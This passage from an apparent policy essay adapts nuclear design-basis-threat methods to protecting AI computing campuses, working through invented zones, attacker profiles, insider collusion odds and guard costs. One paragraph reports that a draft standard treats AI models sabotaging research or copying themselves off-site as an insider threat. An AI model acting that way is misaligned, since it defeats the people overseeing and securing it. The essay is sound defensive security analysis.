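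Ranking attackers by resources also places cheap, violent attacks too low on the scale. Seth Pendley, who plotted to bomb the Amazon data centre in Virginia, needed explosives rather than hacking skills. His plot's size puts it near the bottom of the scale, where RAND gives an armed break-in the lowest score. A developer could meet SL2 and still be poorly prepared for a bomber like him. A DBT avoids this problem by setting each attribute separately, so it can combine a small group with a large vehicle bomb.

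Inside help is also defined less precisely than in a DBT. RAND's OC3 includes an employee acting alone and, separately, a group of ten outsiders who start with no access. The group might bribe someone, which the experts thought more likely than not to work. But the definition doesn't specify how many insiders there would be, or whether one would open a door during an attack or join in the violence. A site manager needs to know both the number of insiders and what they would do to decide which doors should require two people.

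Unlike the public reactor DBT, the levels cover how much time and money the attackers have. Both matter a great deal for theft and tampering, because an operation that can spend years on one target might corrupt a supplier or place an employee long before anyone approaches the building. A description of weapons and vehicles would not cover that.

### Protecting the copies and keeping the service running

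RAND limited its 2024 report to the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It acknowledged that developers also need to protect a model from tampering and keep it available, but it did not cover either subject or the corruption of training data. Its scale therefore covers a bombing that destroys the processors only if the bombing helps someone steal the weights.

Some defences against theft can make sabotage more damaging. RAND wants developers to keep track of every copy of the weights and store them in few places, because attackers may find a poorly guarded copy. But Amazon's customers in Bahrain kept their data because they had copies elsewhere. At SL5, a developer may not keep any alternative way of recovering a lost encryption key, and security takes strong priority over keeping the service running. Those rules make sense against a spy, but a saboteur could make the stored weights unusable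 by destroying the keys. A developer that fears both would have to pay for several distant copies with equally strong protection.

Later work gives sabotage more attention. IAPS treats it as a danger alongside theft, and RAND's design for secure inference sites is meant to prevent manipulation of the model as well as theft. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, start from the losses that an AI data centre must avoid and leave the details of the threat until later. Reactor analysts similarly work back from core damage to target sets. Starting from losses makes sabotage harder to overlook, because an outage would be on the list before anyone considered who might cause it. The owner would still have to decide how strong an attacker to assume.

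### Letting developers choose

RAND would probably reply that a set of levels does not have to be a DBT. Its 2024 report describes its benchmarks as neither "a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their version "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The levels show what it would take to stop a given attacker, and each developer can choose one according to the risk. A company might protect an ordinary model at SL2 and a much more dangerous one at SL4. A single DBT for every site would be too strict for the ordinary model or too weak for the dangerous one.

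This is a good argument for having several levels. The Department of Energy also assumed different attackers at different sites, and the danger at a computing campus can change with each new model. RAND rightly argues for defining the levels in advance, because organisations that write their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of strong security. Those differences matter more when a failure would harm people outside the company.

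A regulator chooses the level when it sets a DBT, but these proposals mostly leave that choice to the developer, who also pays for the protection. RAND's report, NIST's draft and NPSA's guidance are all advice, and the SL5 Task Force has no power to compel anyone. Even the external reviewers that RAND recommends from SL2 upwards would normally work for the developer.

IAPS suggests that governments could use a standard to set conditions for exports and for buying AI services. This could make a level binding on some developers without a new regulator. But a government that wrote SL4 into a contract would still have to specify the armed intruders and their equipment before its inspectors could test the guards.

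## A threat statement for a computing campus, worked through

The IAEA's steps can supply the details about intruders that RAND's levels leave out. A limited search found no published proposal to set a design-basis threat (DBT) for AI sites, so this example has no official model. The campus, the attacker groups and the numbers in the profiles are invented.

The campus draws one gigawatt and belongs to an American AI developer. The company trains its most capable model there and runs older models for customers, including several hospitals and a state government.

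### Harms and zones

The regulator begins with the harms it wants to prevent, as Comer and Young do, and chooses three:

- someone takes a complete, usable copy of the most capable model's weights off the site
- someone secretly alters that model or the hardware it runs on
- the campus loses more than half its computing for over a month.

It leaves out short outages and stolen processors, because the owner bears most of those losses and already has a good reason to prevent them. It then grades each part of the campus by the worst harm an attack there could cause, with grade 1 the most serious:

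| Zone | What it contains | Worst result of an attack | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model halls | processors running the most capable model, and its encryption keys | theft, which nobody can undo, or tampering | 1 |
| Control rooms and parts store | software that assigns work, building controls, equipment awaiting installation | tampering, or help for a theft | 1 |
| Power and cooling | substation, generators, pumps | months without most of the computing | 2 |
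| Customer halls | older models, little better than free ones | a partial outage | 3 |
| Offices and outer grounds | staff, visitors, deliveries | information that helps an attacker | 4 |

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard instead divides a site into "Red Zones", which contain every system with a network path to protected information, and "Black Zones", which have no such path. Within the Red Zones, "Weight Enclaves" isolate the machines that handle the weights directly. This works well for protecting secrets, but a cooling plant could be in a Black Zone even if losing it would stop the whole campus. A regulator that cares about sabotage also has to grade zones by physical damage.

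The top grade may cover a large area. Training a large model spreads its weights over thousands of processors, so the model halls could take up most of the campus during a training run. The draft standard does not specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. The regulator would also have to define what it is protecting, because existing standards do not define weights, saved copies and training runs as critical data, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

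### Listing and screening the attackers

There is little direct evidence about thieves. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The American Security Project adds that companies rarely report physical intrusions at data centres, because no rule requires it. The analysts therefore have to rely on spying and attacks in other industries. They describe seven groups:

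| Group | Motivation and intention | Capability | Confidence in the evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Foreign intelligence service | wants the weights; might tamper with the model | recruits staff, uses false identities, can wait for years | medium | keep |
| B. Employee acting on principle | wants to publish the weights | authorised access to the model halls | low | keep |
| C. Violent anti-AI group | wants to stop the training | five people with firearms, explosives and a van | medium | keep |
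| D. Lone bomber | wants publicity | one person with explosives and a car | high | keep |
| E. Hardware robbers | want processors to sell | eight people with firearms and lorries | high | cut: no intention to cause a listed harm |
| F. Protesters | want the campus closed | two hundred people with banners | high | cut: unable to cause a listed harm |
| G. Foreign armed forces | would strike in a war | missiles and long-range drones | medium | assign to the state |

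Group A has the most resources but may use little force. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes states as the attackers most likely to tamper with AI models, but notes that they risk diplomatic damage and retaliation if identified. An intelligence service that wants to stay hidden will usually prefer recruiting a technician to launching an armed attack in the United States. The regulator therefore assumes that this group is highly skilled and patient but has no firearms.

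Group B stays on the list despite the weak evidence, because one person could cause irreversible harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that some employees might release model weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology. It argues that publishing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction could be far more dangerous than losing it to a rival superpower, since terrorists could then use it too.

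Leaving out the robbers is a closer decision, because they might carry off a storage device without knowing what is on it. The regulator accepts that risk because the company encrypts stored weights and keeps the keys elsewhere on the campus. It records that reason, which would no longer hold if the company changed its practice.

The protesters could matter indirectly. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how a rival state could use information operations to stir up existing resentment of data centres and the power and water projects that supply them. Such a campaign wouldn't make the protesters capable of stopping the campus, but the police should watch for people moving from group F to group C.

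The SL5 Task Force counts AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the site as a distinct insider threat, although its first draft contains no measures specific to them. Thiergart warns that such systems could act with a degree of autonomy that existing insider programmes have never had to handle. A DBT has no obvious place for an insider of this kind. The regulator could require the owner to assume that any equipment an AI system can operate might fail at the worst moment. If a model controls the doors or cameras, the guards would have to plan for an attack in which those doors open or those cameras shut off.

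### The two profiles

Groups A and B want to copy something unnoticed, while C and D want to break something. NPSA's distinction between covert and forcible attacks supports writing a separate profile for each kind:

| Attribute | Theft with inside help | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Number | two outsiders on the site, with hackers helping remotely | six |
| Organisation | one team under outside direction | one group or two |
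| Skill | covert entry, knowledge of the site's computers | firearms, explosives, basic knowledge of power and cooling |
| Weapons | none | firearms and explosives |
| Tools | copying equipment, false papers | hand and power tools, a small drone |
| Transport | a contractor's vehicle | one van, also usable as a bomb |
| Inside help | one active insider, who may also act alone | one passive insider |
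| Preparation | up to three years | several months |
| Intent | remove a usable copy, or alter the model, unnoticed | stop most of the computing for over a month |
| Willingness to die | no | yes |

The regulator has raised the armed group from five people to six because it knows little about how such groups recruit. It has also added a row for preparation time, which the public reactor DBT lacks, because a thief with enough time can get an accomplice hired.

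Whether the thieves have one active insider or two matters a great deal, because the SL5 Task Force requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone works in a Red Zone. A disloyal technician acting alone would have a witness, but two conspirators on the same shift could satisfy the rule by working together. NIST's general catalogue of controls, on which the draft builds, suggests rotating the people who authorise sensitive actions to make collusion harder.

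Suppose 50 people have access, two of them are conspirators, and a computer pairs people at random for each of 200 shifts a year. The conspirators have about a 98 per cent chance of sharing at least one shift during the year. If a limit on copying speed means they need two shifts in a row, and they can't resume an interrupted copy, their chance falls to about 8 per cent. Rotation is therefore much more useful when something else slows the theft.

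The draft also takes its alarm response times from the rules for rooms that hold American intelligence secrets. Under those rules, guards have five minutes to respond where secret material is in the open and fifteen where it is locked in approved containers. A running model can't be locked in a container, so five minutes seems the better comparison for the model halls.

A five-minute guard response may be too slow against saboteurs. If they need four minutes after the first alarm to wreck the cooling pumps, the guards arrive a minute late. The owner could add stronger doors, post guards closer, or install a second set of pumps far enough away that the same attack would not reach both sets.

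### What the state has to handle

The regulator writes a second list for everything it has left out of the profiles:

| Threat | Who prepares for it |
|---|---|
| Missiles and long-range drones | armed forces |
| An armed group larger than six | police, then soldiers |
| A foreign service's most advanced hacking tools | intelligence agencies, working with the company |
| Attacks on the off-site substation or water supply | the utilities and police |

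Deterrence may protect against missiles better than any building could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that states could strike a rival's data centres, but that the two leading AI countries, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons. Deterrence would be weakest if one government thought the other was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The paper warns that such fears, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

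If the company built the same campus abroad, the first row might have no name in it. The American Security Project found no legal framework that defines what the American government owes privately owned, American-linked AI sites abroad. Responsibility is also unclear in the United States, because data centres are not a separate category of critical infrastructure and no federal agency leads the response to an attack on them. The think tank wants to make AI data centres the seventeenth such category, under CISA, which would at least make one agency responsible for keeping the second list.

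### When to review the profiles

The regulator reviews the statement every year, and sooner if one of these things happens:

- the company plans a training run much larger than any before
- tests show that a model has gained a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon
- another developer publishes a free model of similar ability, which may justify a lower grade
- the company takes on military customers or sends the weights to another site
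- someone robs or attacks a comparable site.

A jump in capability is an awkward trigger because the company may discover it only after training, when the weights already exist. The company knows how much computing it plans to use before training starts. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests sorting developers by the number of calculations they use to train a model, with the strictest tier above 10^26. This is a rough guide, since a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. The regulator therefore sets a provisional grade before training and corrects it after testing.

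The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is mainly for a developer whose models are close to carrying out AI research without people. The Task Force argues that, at that point, the model is worth more for the company's own research than for serving customers. A rival would then have a stronger reason to steal the model, or to destroy the campus if it couldn't steal it.

According to *AI Sovereignty*, rivals could plausibly target the data centres that train and run military AI, as they once listed airfields and missile silos as targets. Accepting military work might therefore make the state's list much more urgent, even if both profiles stayed the same.

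### Ten copies and ten sites

So far the regulator has considered only one campus. Suppose the company copies the weights to ten campuses, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a theft in any year. The chance that thieves succeed at one or more is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. Other numbers of sites give these results:

| Sites holding the weights | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
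|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 45% |

To bring the total risk for ten sites back to 2 per cent, the company would have to reduce the risk at each one to about 0.2 per cent. A reactor regulator doesn't face this problem in the same form, because a release at one plant harms the people around that plant. The ten campuses all hold the same model, so a theft from any one of them is a loss for all ten.

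The 18 per cent figure assumes that the risks at the ten sites are independent. It is probably too high if the main danger is a flaw shared by all ten, since thieves would then tend to succeed everywhere or nowhere. But thieves can also look for the worst-guarded copy. If one campus has a 10 per cent risk and the other nine still have 2 per cent, the total rises to about 25 per cent.

Extra sites reduce the harm from outages. Suppose each of the ten campuses has a 2 per cent chance of a long outage in a year, and any eight can carry the full load. Customers lose service only if at least three are out at once. The probability of that is about 0.09 per cent, even if every outage lasts all year. With a single campus, it would be 2 per cent. This calculation also assumes that outages are independent, which would not be true if an enemy attacked one site after another, as Ukraine did with Yandex.

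The company can avoid part of this conflict by running its most dangerous model at only one or two campuses and its ordinary models at all ten. The other campuses can store encrypted backups without the keys. The SL5 Task Force confines each Weight Enclave to one facility and requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. These restrictions lower the risk of theft, but the task force acknowledges that they could make training across several sites infeasible.

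### What the guards would cost

No public figure covers a guard force like this one, so the estimate rests on assumptions:

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | 30 posts staffed day and night, five guards for each post, $100,000 per guard | $15 million |
| Barriers, sensors and secure entrances | $200 million, spread over ten years | $20 million |
| Total security | | $35 million |
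| Campus | $40 billion, spread over five years | $8 billion |

Each post needs about five guards because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works perhaps 1,800 of them. That makes 150 guards, somewhat more than the average of 125 at American reactor sites in 2007. On these assumptions, physical security costs about 0.4 per cent of what the campus costs. If each guard cost three times as much, the share would still be only 0.8 per cent.

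A small reduction in risk could justify the expense. If a successful attack destroyed $10 billion of equipment, spending $35 million a year would break even by lowering the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.35 percentage points. Nobody can show that guards would achieve this, for the same reason that nobody could calculate the odds of reactor sabotage. The comparison also leaves out harm to anyone other than the owner.

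If escorts, searches and the two-person rule made the campus 2 per cent less productive, it would lose $160 million a year, more than four times the cost of the guards and barriers. The most secure designs restrict work much further, and RAND acknowledges that their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many uses. A developer is therefore more likely to resist rules about how its researchers work than a requirement to hire another twenty guards.

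### Objections to using the method

Reactor rules excuse private companies from defending against enemies of the United States, but the most likely thief at a computing campus may be a foreign state. That exclusion makes little sense for a bribed technician, who can carry a drive out the door no matter who pays the bribe. The theft profile therefore covers thieves regardless of sponsor, as the reactor DBT has done explicitly since 2007.

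But a company will need help defending against some of what a state can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects developers at RAND's two highest security levels to seek advice from intelligence and security agencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers also lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. A regulator that expects a company to stop a state's agents should therefore tell the company how those agents work.

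Another objection is that a thief would rather break in over the network than in person. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* treats a physical attack on the facility as a last resort and calls copying the weights trivial for someone with unrestricted access. This is a good reason to secure the computers first. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) also concentrates on the computing environment.

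Reducing the risk of theft over the network would make the physical route more important. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 10 per cent over the network and 1 per cent through the building. Guards are then a minor concern, but if the company cuts the network risk to 0.5 per cent, the building accounts for about two thirds of the remaining risk. A developer that disconnects its most sensitive network from the outside world, as the SL5 draft requires, leaves thieves little choice but to find someone who can get inside. The objection also hardly applies to an attacker who wants to bomb the site.

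Models also change faster than governments revise a DBT. The Department of Energy once took 21 months, and a developer may release several models in that time. A better model mainly changes how much harm a theft would do, not how easily attackers can physically break in, so the regulator can move the campus to a higher grade without rewriting the profiles. It could agree on a profile for each grade in advance and use the triggers to determine which one applies. A company that expects to train much more capable models should build for the highest grade it might need.

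The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. If the real profiles were secret, the public couldn't tell whether six saboteurs was a serious estimate or the number the existing guards could already beat. Some secrecy is necessary, and NPSA advises data centre owners to keep sensitive design details out of public planning documents. The regulator could still publish which kinds of group it considered, why it cut some of them, and who handles the rest. Auditors with security clearance would have to examine what stays secret, as GAO did at the NRC. The public would have to trust the auditors, which is better than trusting the regulator alone.

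The industry might also influence the threat statement, as GAO suspected had happened at the NRC. The danger may be greater with AI, because a few companies hold most of the technical knowledge and much of the evidence about past incidents. IAPS wants companies and governments to share information about security incidents and near misses, which would give the regulator evidence of its own. The low cost of guards also helps a little, because companies would save less by arguing for five attackers instead of six. They would gain more by arguing that their models are not dangerous enough for the top grade.

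Finally, one profile may suit few sites. A campus that trains a frontier model has different problems from one that only runs ordinary models for customers, and a site near a war has different problems again. Bloomberg Government found that some companies already review their exposure partly by location. This is a sound objection to a single national DBT for every data centre, but each of the two profiles here covers a particular harm, so a site without dangerous weights could drop the theft profile and keep the sabotage one. The regulator would need to write a new profile only where a site faced a different kind of attacker.

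### Who should choose the attacker

A government could write the DBT itself, set fixed protections for each grade of site, or let owners assess their own threats and have outsiders review the result. The main differences are these:

| | Government DBT | Graded baselines | Owner assessment with outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the attacker | the regulator | whoever writes the standard, once for each grade | the owner |
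| What the owner gets | secret profiles and freedom to design a defence | a list of required measures | a duty to assess threats and write a plan |
| Who checks | government inspectors, with mock attacks | auditors with a checklist | an outside reviewer |
| Where it fits best | a few sites with very dangerous models | many similar sites | sites with unusual local threats |
| Main weakness | slow, and needs skilled government staff | a site can pass the audit and still lose to a capable attacker | the owner saves money by assuming a weaker attacker |

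Mitch and colleagues offer the closest published comparison. They studied American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the power grid and other industries, and interviewed 17 people. They outlined four ways to govern AI security: rules that the government enforces, approval for federal use, certification by an industry body, and self-regulation with government help. They rate the enforced rules highest for security and compliance, but also the most burdensome for companies. These ratings are informed judgements, because they say there was too little public data to tell firmly which existing regime produces the best security.

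Their enforced option would both prescribe measures and require results. Congress would give an institute in the Commerce Department power over developers of high-risk models. Developers in the top tier would write security plans, admit inspectors and undergo government penetration tests, in which friendly experts try to break in. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million, and the institute could halt training. One sample requirement is to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from reaching, removing or altering the weights. It identifies the type of attacker but doesn't specify how many people might come or what tools they would bring. A DBT could specify both without changing the rest of the scheme.

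Baselines are easier to apply widely because an auditor can check whether a door has two locks without knowing any secret information. But one security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies may meet the listed requirements and assume they are secure. Baselines also go out of date, as a government DBT could. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, had not reviewed or updated its computer security guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

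An owner's assessment of its own site needs the strongest outside check. The Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own computer security. Audits of a sample of contractors in 2019 found that they did not consistently apply the required controls, and many contractors now need an independent assessment. The SL5 Task Force lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager certify its facilities, but asks whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. Judging by the contractors' record, self-certification probably doesn't give that assurance.

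For the invented campus, I would have the government write the DBT for the model halls, the control rooms and the power and cooling plant, because failures there could harm many people outside the company. Mitch and colleagues note that the small number of frontier developers makes closer, more tailored oversight possible. Baselines should be enough for the customer halls. The owner could assess local threats and add to the government's profiles, but should not be able to remove anything from them.
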